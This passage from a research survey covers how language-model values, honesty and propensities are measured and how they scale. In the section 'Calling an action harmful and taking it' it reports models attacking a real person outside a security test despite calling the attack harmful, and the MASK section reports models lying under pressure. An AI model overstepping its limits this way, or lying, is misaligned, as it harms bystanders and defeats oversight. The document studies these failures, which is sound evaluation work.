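Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks, and 680 is the constant for 16 items. A value's two ranks typically differ by about 5.8 places at ρ = 0.2 and by about 3.6 places at ρ = 0.7.

Mahajan and colleagues compared three elicitation protocols, or rules for obtaining and scoring answers. In the first, the model had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas. In the second, it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions. In the third, it could give these neutral answers to the dilemmas too. The researchers excluded all neutral answers from the rankings.

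When neutral answers were allowed for the general questions only, agreement between the two rankings rose in most models, and in Llama 3.1 405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they were allowed for both, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models. For 16 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability, the researchers correlated that score with the agreement between stated and enacted values:

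| Stated values | Enacted values | Rank correlation with capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | -0.20 | 0.47 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | -0.04 | 0.88 |

All three protocols use the same models, values and dilemmas, but an analyst would report that more capable models act more in line with their stated values only when using the middle one. The other two give no trend to fit.

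The one trend is also uncertain. With 16 models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the data follow a straight line, was 0.42 with a p-value of 0.11. Capability is not the same as size, and the models came from different developers.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to removing weak preferences. If a model barely favors privacy over creativity, a forced answer may depend on the wording or the order of the options. Many such answers scramble the middle of the ranking. Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of replies to the general questions, so the filter removed a lot.

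The same filter could also create a trend with capability. Suppose half of each model's preferences are strong and match its behavior 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and match it 50% of the time. The models differ only in how well they recognize a weak preference. The small model gives neutral answers at random. The medium model gives them for three quarters of its weak preferences and a quarter of its strong ones. The large model gives them for all of its weak preferences and none of its strong ones.

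| Model | Agreement, forced | Agreement, neutral answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 70% |
| Medium | 70% | 80% |
| Large | 70% | 90% |

The rising column could reflect growing skill at using the neutral option or a real convergence of values and behavior, and the published correlations can't distinguish the two. Checking would require asking each model the same questions with and without the neutral option, then testing whether the pairs it calls equal are also the ones where its forced answers vary with the wording.

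Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas causes a different problem: it leaves too few decisions. If a model is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain for ranking 16 values. Suppose the true correlation between stated and enacted rankings is 0.8. If both measurements have a reliability of 0.9, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × sqrt(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.72. If the reliability of the enacted ranking falls to 0.1, the expected observed correlation falls to 0.24. The remaining dilemmas are also probably unusual, and they differ between models, so the models' scores are not directly comparable.

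Forced choices can't simply replace neutral answers, even when they are consistent. In the Google study, models told to choose an action chose the same one in over 90% of samples on average, even when people were evenly split. This consistency could reflect a strong preference or just a reliable way of breaking ties, and only a protocol with a neutral option can help tell the two apart.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions and told it to follow the order strictly in the dilemmas. Agreement rarely improved and often fell, including in every Claude model. This suggests that failure to recall their priorities doesn't fully explain the gap. But a strict order is more rigid than what the models had stated, since a value that usually takes priority may still reasonably rank below a much weaker one when little is at stake.

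### Calling an action harmful and taking it

General values always leave room for exceptions, so the most informative way to compare a model's stated values with its behavior is to ask it about the exact action it is about to take. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an opportunity to do this after July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer during one of AISI's security tests. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

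*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

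The size of the gap depended on the question here too. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch. A direct question may also make a model consider something it otherwise would not. The models' reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they call their evidence for the causes indirect. The lesson for measuring dispositions is that a model can give near-perfect answers about an action and still take it 100% of the time.

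### Three readings of the gap

One interpretation is that stated values are a poor measure of a model's disposition. On this view, models learn from their training text how a pleasant assistant describes itself, and they repeat that description when they answer questionnaires. If so, the only disposition to measure is the one shown in behavior, and a better questionnaire might measure it more accurately. The improvement that *Mind the Gap* found after removing weak preferences supports this interpretation for at least part of the gap between stated values and behavior.

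Another possibility is that stating values and acting on them are separate dispositions, so training could change one without the other. A model may have a lasting tendency to endorse honesty when asked, even if that tendency doesn't predict whether it lies under pressure. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning made self-reports on the five personality traits about 40% less variable, yet those reports still did not predict behavior. An unreliable questionnaire can't explain that combination, but it could arise if the questionnaire reliably measures something other than the disposition behind the behavior.

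The third reading comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* describes how Kaiser and colleagues developed it. They treat statements and actions as items on a single scale, like easy and hard questions in an exam. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries* applies the idea to environmental protection. Expressing concern takes almost no effort, recycling cardboard takes some, and living without a car takes much more. A person who expresses concern but drives to work has passed an easy item and failed a hard one, so their words and actions may not be inconsistent.

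In Campbell's original, strict version, anyone who does something hard should also do everything easier. Kaiser and colleagues use a probabilistic version, the Rasch model, which allows exceptions. For language models, this reading would mean that staying honest when a lie would keep a task from failing is harder than saying that honesty comes first.

The three readings lead to different predictions. If statements and actions belong on one scale, models that behave better should also make the corresponding statements more often, and few models should act on a value, which is harder, while refusing to state it, which is easier. If they are separate dispositions, statements should predict answers to new questions and actions should predict actions in new tasks, with little connection between the two. If stated values are merely a poor measure, changing the wording, adding neutral answers or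 matching the questions more closely to the tasks should strengthen the connection between statements and actions.

Most existing questionnaires can't distinguish these readings because their statements are too easy to agree with. Suppose 90 of 100 models say they put honesty first and 40 act honestly. If saying and acting are unrelated, about four models would act honestly without saying they put honesty first. If both fall on one strict scale, none would. That difference is too small to detect, given ordinary measurement error. If only 50 models made the statement, the numbers would be 20 and zero, which are easy to tell apart. The self-ratings of impulsiveness in the Google study, all on the same side of the scale, resemble the first case. So does the replay, where the models consistently said the attack would cause harm but differed in how often they carried it out.

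Statements need to pose choices difficult enough that models disagree about them, such as whether to report one's own mistake when the report would cancel the project. An analyst would need dozens of models, several statements and several tasks for each value, and repeated measurements of each statement and task. Training versions of one base model toward a behavior at different strengths would help, because if stated values and behavior belong on one scale, the stated values should change with the behavior.

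The persona results are rough early evidence, and they conflict. If a persona raised agreement with a questionnaire item from 50% to 88%, an increase of 2 in log-odds, a related behavior should rise from 30% to 76%, assuming both lie on a single scale and are equally sensitive. Han and colleagues found almost no change in behavior, which counts against a single scale. Shah and colleagues found that questionnaire answers and behavior moved together in most of their models, but for characters the models were playing. For now, it seems safer to assume that the two reflect separate dispositions, and a questionnaire score should not replace a task until someone has shown that it predicts that task across models and sizes.

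### Could the gap itself be the dependent variable?

A company might want to forecast the gap between stated values and behavior directly, because a model that sounds more principled as it grows but does not behave better poses a particular risk. Possible measures, such as the deviation D and the correlation between rankings, can suggest opposite conclusions about a weak model. A model that answers everything at random endorses a principle half the time and follows it half the time, so its true deviation is zero, which suggests perfect consistency. However, its two rankings are unrelated, so their expected correlation is also zero, which suggests no consistency.

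A small gap between the values a model states and what it does isn't necessarily good. A model that endorses honesty in 60% of questions and acts honestly in 60% of tasks has no gap, but a model that endorses honesty in 95% of questions and acts honestly in 80% of tasks behaves better despite its 15-point gap.

The gap in rates can also change direction when the underlying disposition changes steadily. Suppose the one-scale reading is right, and acting on a value is always 2 harder than stating it in log-odds. Four models of increasing size move up the scale in equal steps:

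| Model | States the value | Acts on it | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 27% | 5% | 22 | 2 |
| Second | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2 |
| Third | 95% | 73% | 22 | 2 |
| Largest | 99% | 95% | 4 | 2 |

The gap between the two items is constant in log-odds, because it is just the difference in their difficulty. In percentage points, the same gap widens and then narrows as models grow, which could be mistaken for models becoming more hypocritical and then less so. If the log-odds gap did change with size, that would be evidence against a single scale with equally sensitive items.

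Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It becomes infinite if a model never states a principle that it later follows. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had the largest possible deviation, 1.000, so the divergence should be infinite. The reported value is 2.514, which must therefore depend on an adjustment for zeros, as log-odds computed from a zero count do.

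It is better to fit separate curves to the statements and the actions, using the same models and the same answer options at every size, and to report the share of neutral answers with both. An analyst can then subtract one curve from the other in log-odds to get the gap. The gap will be less certain than either curve. If each point has an independent standard error of 0.2, the gap has a standard error of 0.28, and detecting a trend in it takes about twice as many samples as detecting an equally steep trend in the behavior alone.

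## Can psychometric models put behavior on a common scale?

Two tests of the same disposition often give different rates because one contains stronger temptations than the other. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, deal with it using item response theory. They estimate one number for each subject and separate numbers for each test item, so that a hard test doesn't count against the people who took it.

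### Item response theory

The most common version is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = s(a(θ - b)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x))

P is the probability that a subject passes an item. θ (theta) is the subject's latent trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. A subject whose θ equals b passes half the time, and a larger a makes P rise more sharply with θ around that point. The log-odds of passing are a(θ - b).

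For honesty, passing an item could mean telling the truth, and difficulty would be the strength of the temptation to lie. Here are two models and two kinds of item, all with a = 1:

| | Mild temptation (b = -1) | Strong temptation (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 73% honest | 12% honest |
| Model B (θ = 1) | 88% honest | 27% honest |

If one laboratory gave A only mild items and another gave B only strong ones, the rates would be 73% and 27%, and A would look far more honest than B. Item response theory can recover the right order if something links the two tests, such as a few shared items or other models that took both.

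θ is attractive as a dependent variable because it has no upper or lower limit and, if the model fits, doesn't depend on which items the analyst used. Small models could therefore get mild temptations and large models strong ones. This would also make the estimates more precise, because log-odds have their smallest standard error at rates near 50%. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, chose each item according to the model's earlier answers. With about ten items, they reproduced the full ranking of models on several safety benchmarks with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

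The scale has no natural zero, however, because adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually set the zero at the average of the models they tested, so adding new models can shift the scores of old ones. All the points on a scaling curve would therefore need to come from the same calibration.

### When more is not better

In the standard model, a higher θ always helps. This makes sense for a capability, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that too much of a propensity can be as harmful as too little. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average. A reckless subject takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so only subjects whose willingness to take risks falls between two limits choose the best option.

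They model this with one rising curve and one falling curve, multiplied together:

P = A · s(a'(θ - l)) · s(a'(u - θ))

Here l is the lower limit and u is the upper limit. If u is infinite, the falling curve equals 1 everywhere and the model reduces to the standard one.

Multiplying two curves without any adjustment causes a problem. With limits of -2 and 2 and a = 1, even a perfectly neutral subject would pass only 78% of the time. With limits of -0.5 and 0.5, it would pass 39% of the time. But narrow limits should mean that an item demands more precision, not that everyone fails it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore take r, half the distance between the limits, and set

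a' = a + e^(1/r) - 1 and A = 1/s(a'r)^2

The first adjustment makes the curve steeper when the limits are close together, and the second raises its peak to exactly 1. For limits of -2 and 2, r is 2, a' is 1.65 and A is 1.075:

| θ | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.17 |

The curve is symmetric, so -3 gives the same result as 3. The probability of success stays close to one half at either limit, so difficulty keeps the meaning it has in the standard model.

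GPT-4.1 sets the limits of each item. It is given a rubric that describes levels of the propensity from -3 to +3, and it works outward from 0 in both directions until it predicts that a subject at that level would no longer choose the right answer. Because the rubric fixes the scale, one model's θ doesn't depend on which other models were in the study.

The last step is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the θ that makes the model's full set of successes and failures most probable. The formula gives the probability of each result at any candidate θ. A failure on the item above has a probability of 0.10 at θ = 1 and 0.83 at θ = 3, so it moves the estimate outward, while successes on items with similar limits move it back in.

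### Four propensities and seven prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested for a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They wrote 1,412 multiple-choice items that were meant to be easy, so that wrong answers would reflect bias and not lack of skill. In one item, a researcher chooses between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, and a 75.2% chance of $515. The guaranteed $500 is both the cautious choice and the best one, so extreme caution does no harm. GPT-4.1 set the limits for this item at -1 and +3.

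They ran twelve models without a system prompt and then with each of seven system prompts that ranged from an absolute preference for one extreme to an absolute preference for the other. The correlation between the prompted level and the estimated θ was at least 0.9 in 37 of 48 combinations of model and propensity. For extraversion, it reached 0.9 in only four of the twelve models.

So θ usually moves in the same direction as behavior. But the test is fairly easy, because the prompts describe the behavior in much the same terms as the rubrics. For example, the prompt for strong risk aversion instructs the model to take the safer option unless the risky one is worth more than twice as much. A model that can follow written rules should end up near the requested level.

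Some of the individual estimates are also hard to believe. GPT-4o had a θ of -0.34 when told to prefer risk mildly and -1.34 when told to have no preference, so the neutral instruction appeared to make it more risk-seeking. The reported measure of fit was slightly negative, which normally means that the curve describes the answers worse than a constant success rate would. The same estimate and poor fit appear for GPT-4o with no prompt, and for OpenAI's o1 with either no prompt or the neutral one. The reported standard error was only 0.02 each time, so a small standard error doesn't show that the curve fits well. o1 also received an estimate of -13.68 with a standard error of 393, probably because its answers were so one-sided that nothing limited how extreme θ could be. Log-odds have the same problem when a count is zero.

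### Do propensities help to predict success?

The researchers then tested whether information about propensities improves predictions on other tasks. They took 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying text, and had ten models attempt them while prompted to be too hesitant, neutral or too forward. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would get right. One version used each question's demands on 18 capabilities, such as logical reasoning. Another also used the question's limits for ultracrepidarianism.

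A classifier's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding the propensity limits raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703 for the hesitant models, from 0.673 to 0.689 for the neutral ones and from 0.670 to 0.689 for the forward ones.

A repeat of the comparison used twelve models and six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. When the classifier had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, propensities added only 0.0015, which was not significant. On a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the twelve models.

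These gains are small but fairly consistent. They are weaker evidence for θ than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behavior on others, but the classifiers' inputs describe the questions and don't include θ. The results support annotating items with limits. Supporting θ itself would require estimating it on one set of tasks and showing that it predicts which of two equally capable models does better on another.

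The same data do justify using two limits, because replacing each pair with its midpoint generally made predictions worse. A midpoint of 0 can describe either an item on which the propensity makes no difference or one that only a perfectly neutral subject can pass.

### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, which do not include honesty or sycophancy. They grouped the 28 into survival (risk aversion and temporal discounting, the tendency to value later rewards less), needs such as power and affiliation, the five main personality traits, influence (including cooperativeness, altruism and narcissism), and ten values such as tradition and security.

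GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 items from expert rubrics, using ten settings per propensity, such as financial advice or cybersecurity. Each item has a right answer, a biased answer, and a third answer that is wrong for some other reason. Half of the propensities have 420 items each, but conformity has only 48.

GPT-5.1 then judged the limits of each item without seeing the ones GPT-4o had aimed for. Both limits matched GPT-4o's targets exactly on 30.5% of the items, and both were within one level on 83.2%. This agreement doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can tell a strong temptation from a weak one, because a simple guess would do better. Each item targets bias in only one direction, and its limit on that side is 0, 1 or 2 levels from neutral, with equal numbers of items at each distance. An annotator that recognized the direction and always answered 1 would match 33.3% of items exactly and be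 within one level on all of them.

Romero and colleagues say that this check tests only internal consistency, that there is no ground truth for the right limits, and that the rubrics will be useful if they help predict what AI systems do. They have not yet used the battery to estimate θ for any model.

### Does an item measure the same trait in a small and a large model?

Plotting a trait against model size assumes measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) formally defines this as the requirement that, among subjects with the same trait level, the distribution of scores doesn't depend on their group. In a scaling law, the groups are model sizes. The funding question above would violate invariance if small models couldn't compare a 75.2% chance of $515 with a certain $500, because they would then fail it for reasons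 unrelated to their attitude toward risk.

The two-sided model is especially vulnerable to such failures. Its success probability is exactly 1 at the midpoint, so it has no room for a neutral subject that makes a careless mistake. Suppose three models are perfectly neutral and every item has limits of -2 and 2. Occasional slips alone would produce these estimates:

| Model | Share of items failed by accident | True θ | Estimated distance from 0 |
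|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Medium | 5% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Large | 1% | 0 | 0.32 |

Measured bias would shrink smoothly with model size only because larger models make fewer mistakes. It would help to estimate each model's slip rate, or how often it makes such mistakes, from items where the propensity doesn't affect the answer.

Psychometricians look for violations of invariance by testing for differential item functioning. They match subjects from two groups on the overall trait and check whether one group still does better on a particular item. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this test to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score, 13 of 398 items favored one developer. When they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded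 in longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text, only one item still did. They caution that the narrower matching could also hide real differences between developers.

The same test for differential item functioning can compare small and large models, but it detects only changes that differ between items. If every item becomes harder for small models by the same amount c, the log-odds are a(θ - (b + c)), which equals a((θ - c) - b), so the data can't distinguish harder items from a weaker trait. An analyst therefore also needs some items that are known to work the same way at every size. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for translated benchmarks, since language affects overall performance and leaves no obvious way to match the groups.

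Questionnaire scores can also reflect a habit of choosing high numbers rather than the trait being tested. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured this problem directly. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item ("I worry about things") indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item ("I keep my cool") indicates less. A real trait therefore moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whereas a habit of choosing high numbers moves them in the same direction.

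Among 20,993 people, the correlation between average answers to the two kinds of item ranged from -0.82 to -0.69 across the five main personality traits. Among 56 language models, it was positive, ranging from 0.61 to 0.81. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation between subjects that comes from response habits is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

Part of the contrast may come from models having unusually similar traits, since the formula gives response bias as a share rather than an amount. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the ten proprietary models had no more response bias than the median person. Even so, a questionnaire that mostly measures response habits can't rank models by their traits.

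Item keying could even determine the direction of a scaling curve. Suppose two models both have a true trait level of 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, but the small one adds a point to every rating. On forward-keyed items, the small model scores 4 and the large one 3, so the trait seems to fall with size. On reverse-keyed items, the small model's answer of 4 counts as 2, so the trait seems to rise. An equal mix of the two gives the correct flat line. Across 46 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, Meyer and colleagues found that response bias declined only weakly with size (correlations with the logarithm of size were between -0.14 and -0.25, none significant).

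*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that some survey researchers consider full invariance too strict a requirement, and that a well-known index of human values fails it across countries. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires items to be equally sensitive to the trait in every group but allows their baselines to differ. This is enough for asking whether a trait has the same correlates in small and large models, but not for a scaling law. A scaling law compares levels of the trait, and a difference in baselines looks exactly like a difference in the trait.

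### Do human traits reappear in models?

Using a single θ also assumes that the items reflect one underlying trait. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, which groups items whose scores tend to rise and fall together across subjects. In people, personality items tend to form five groups, often called the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models' answers did not reproduce these groups.

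Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. Five factors emerged, which Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None had a significant correlation with a Big Five trait after correction for the number of comparisons. The factors were stable when Contreras split the data in half or left out one developer at a time, with one exception: verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. A stricter test of whether the five factors reproduce the correlations between items went badly, with a fit index of 0.646. (Analysts usually want at least 0.95.)

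The most discouraging result for a common scale comes from a smaller study by Contreras, who wrote both direct statements and short scenarios for the same intended dimensions. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation -0.07). If θ were independent of the items, the rankings would be similar. The self-reports also barely predicted behavior. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans.

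Tests of actual responses give clearer factors, but still more than one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated a separate θ for each benchmark. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%: refusal strictness, truthfulness, and what they call contextual harm. They consider at least two factors well established and the third less certain.

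Strictness of refusal is a good real-world case for the two-sided model. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, with a correlation between -0.67 and -0.77. Refusing more can raise a model's HarmBench score and lower its score on the other benchmark. This may also help explain why Petrova and Burden found one dominant component of good behavior while this study did not, since a benchmark that penalizes excess caution keeps the scores from all rising together.

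Even HarmBench alone seems to measure several traits. Stewart and colleagues tested how well psychometric models with one or three latent traits predicted held-out responses. The best one-trait model had a log-loss of 0.322, while a model with separate traits for direct, embedded and copyright requests had a better (lower) log-loss of 0.258. Copyright requests differed most from the others, probably because a model can only reproduce a protected text if it has memorized it. Larger language models tend to memorize more, so a combined refusal score could fall with model size even if willingness to refuse stayed constant.

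Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions. Many items in human questionnaires, such as one about liking parties, make little sense for software, and better instruments might find stable traits. But Contreras found that even items written for chatbots failed to predict what the chatbots did, which suggests that adapting the items may not be enough.

### Models are not independent test-takers

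Standard item response theory treats subjects as independent given their traits, but many language models are related because developers fine-tune each other's open models, train on similar text, and release several versions of one product. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared model parameters and found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links similarities in how models generate text to how often they fail on the same questions.

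A sample of related models carries less information than the same number of independent models. If n models come in families of m, and c is the correlation within a family, the sample carries about as much information as n/(1 + (m - 1)c) independent models. For 80 models in ten families of eight, with a correlation of 0.5, this is about 18. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 came from Alibaba, and two catalog entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

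Item parameters are the hardest to estimate, because a benchmark may have hundreds of them and few models to estimate them from. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their psychometric model separately to two random halves of their sample of language models. On one benchmark, the 25 items that discriminated most in the first half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the second. Adding mild assumptions about plausible parameter values raised this to 68%. But a random split puts related models in both halves, so the items may transfer less well to an unfamiliar family. Leaving out whole families, as Contreras did, is a harder test.

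Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a good reply to this objection. They take their item limits from a rubric, not from a population of models, so relatedness between models can't distort the limits. Relatedness also matters less for the curve itself, since a scaling law needs models that share a training recipe. The best design may be to calibrate the items on many unrelated models and then fit the curve within one family.

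### How much depends on the annotator?

When the limits come from a rubric, the scale depends on the annotator instead of on other models. If GPT-4.1 placed every limit one level too high, every θ would also be one level too high, but the slope with model size would not change. Compressing the scale would be worse because it would flatten the slope. If an annotator squeezed limits that should run from 0 to 2 into the range from 0.5 to 1.5, a model family that moved two levels would appear to move only one. GPT-5.1 shows signs of this compression in the new battery, where it tended to widen the narrow ranges and trim the wide ones.

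In the original study, GPT-4.1 set the limits and identified which option each model had chosen. The authors checked the items themselves, and identifying the chosen option is easy, but a systematic error by the annotator would still affect every model's θ. Annotator models from several developers could each set the limits separately, and people could do the same for a sample of items. An analyst could then refit the curve with each set of limits and report how much the slope changes.

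The scoring method also affects results in population-based studies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models twice. The score changed on a median of 2.8% of items on a benchmark that used a trained classifier, and 25% on one that compared each answer's wording with reference answers. Some of these changes come from the models and their hosting, but part of the difference between the benchmarks probably comes from answers close to the scoring threshold.

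### Has anyone plotted θ against scale?

Apparently no one has used a psychometric model to study how a disposition changes with model size. Meyer and colleagues plotted response bias, but not the traits, against the number of parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated θ for models from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters and used the results to compare benchmarks, shorten tests and detect changed models.

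Romero-Alvarado and colleagues published θ values measured without a system prompt for all twelve models, but again did not plot them against size. Depending on the trait, a positive value means a preference for red, risk aversion, extraversion or ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge). Two pairs of models in their list nearly allow a comparison by size.

| Model | Red over blue | Risk aversion | Extraversion | Ultracrepidarianism |
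|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.28 | -2.79 | 0.59 | -0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | -0.02 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama, 8B | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama, 70B | -0.16 | 0.95 | -0.16 | -0.22 |

In all eight comparisons, the larger model is closer to 0. The larger models may be less biased, or they may just make fewer careless errors, since every item's limits include 0 and every wrong answer pushes the estimate away from it. The comparisons also aren't independent, because DeepSeek made its 70B model by further training Llama 3.3. Some of the fits are poor. For example, the 3B model's risk score was -2.79 without a prompt but only -0.27 when it was prompted to take as much risk as possible.

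*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that ordinary latent-trait models leave out scaling laws and so fail to separate model size from capability, while scaling laws leave out measurement error. Its combined model accounts for both scaling and measurement error, and it outperformed each approach on a public leaderboard. A similar model for dispositions could estimate θ and its slope against model size together, with a separate term for each model's careless errors.

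The first curve may not require new experiments, because the responses that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released include several sizes from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. An analyst could plot strictness of refusal against model size within each family. However, factors other than size also affect θ. In the same study, a system prompt that announced a test and asked for maximum caution raised θ on HarmBench by a median of 1.69. For agents, Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a θ estimated from an agent's results partly reflects the software around the model. The system prompt and this software would both have to stay fixed across sizes.

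## How can honesty be measured separately from knowledge?

Item response theory can correct for how strongly each item tempts a model to be dishonest, but it can't separate honesty from knowledge if every item depends on both. A model's share of true answers can rise just because the model knows more, and on questions about popular misconceptions, that share can fall before it rises.

Suppose three models always state what they believe and are asked about myths, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains. The smallest model has learned nothing about these topics and guesses, so half of its answers are true. The middle one has learned the myths, and only 35% of its answers are true. The largest has also learned the corrections and scores 80%. The scores differ even though all three models are honest.

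TruthfulQA, a 2022 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, has a similar history. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million. Ren and colleagues attribute the early decline to larger models repeating misconceptions more often, and note that the trend reversed with still larger models. A curve fitted to the early models would have wrongly predicted that truthfulness would keep falling, and neither trend is much evidence about honesty.

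### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

The procedure that Ren and colleagues designed for MASK has five steps.

1. Take a proposition with a checkable answer, either a number or one of two options.
2. Ask the model about it neutrally, three times. If there are only two options, ask two indirect questions as well. Consistent answers count as a belief, and inconsistent ones as no belief.
3. In a separate conversation, give the model a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement that would benefit from a false claim. People wrote these prompts, because ones written by language models often contained placeholder names that made them look like tests.
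4. Have another language model convert each reply into a value for the proposition. "Some people say" is too vague to count.
5. Compare the pressured statement with the belief. A match is honest, a mismatch is a lie, and a reply without a clear value is an evasion. Comparing the belief with the true answer gives accuracy as a separate score.

In some examples, the prompt supplies the facts, so the second step is unnecessary. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* counts 274 such examples among the 1,000 public ones.

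Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also let GPT-4o answer under pressure, then removed the pressure and asked it whether its statement was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases labeled as honest or lies.

### More lies, or fewer empty answers?

MASK found a correlation of -0.60 between training compute and honesty across models from several developers. Its published scores include seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which allow a cleaner comparison. In the table, "Neither" covers evasions and missing beliefs.

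| Qwen2.5 | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

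The official honesty score, which penalizes only lies, falls from 84.6% for the smallest model to 50.8% for the largest. But the smallest model gave honest answers less often than the largest. It scored well because most of its results were evasions or missing beliefs (labeled "neither"). Excluding these results cuts the increase in the log-odds of a lie between the two models by more than half, from 1.67 to 0.78.

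The figures near 50% are also suspicious because random answers could produce them. If a model answers yes-or-no questions at random, its three neutral answers agree a quarter of the time, and all five agree 6% of the time. These matching answers are counted as beliefs, and random statements under pressure contradict half of them. The rise from 52% to 68% between 3 and 72 billion parameters is therefore better evidence of a change in honesty than the results for smaller models.

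Other families don't show the same steady increase. In Llama 2, the lying rate rose slightly with size, from 21.5% to 26.7%. In Llama 3.1, it rose from 23.5% at 8 billion parameters to 43.5% at 70 billion, then fell to 28.0% at 405 billion. The rate was also lower for the largest Qwen1.5 model than for the second largest.

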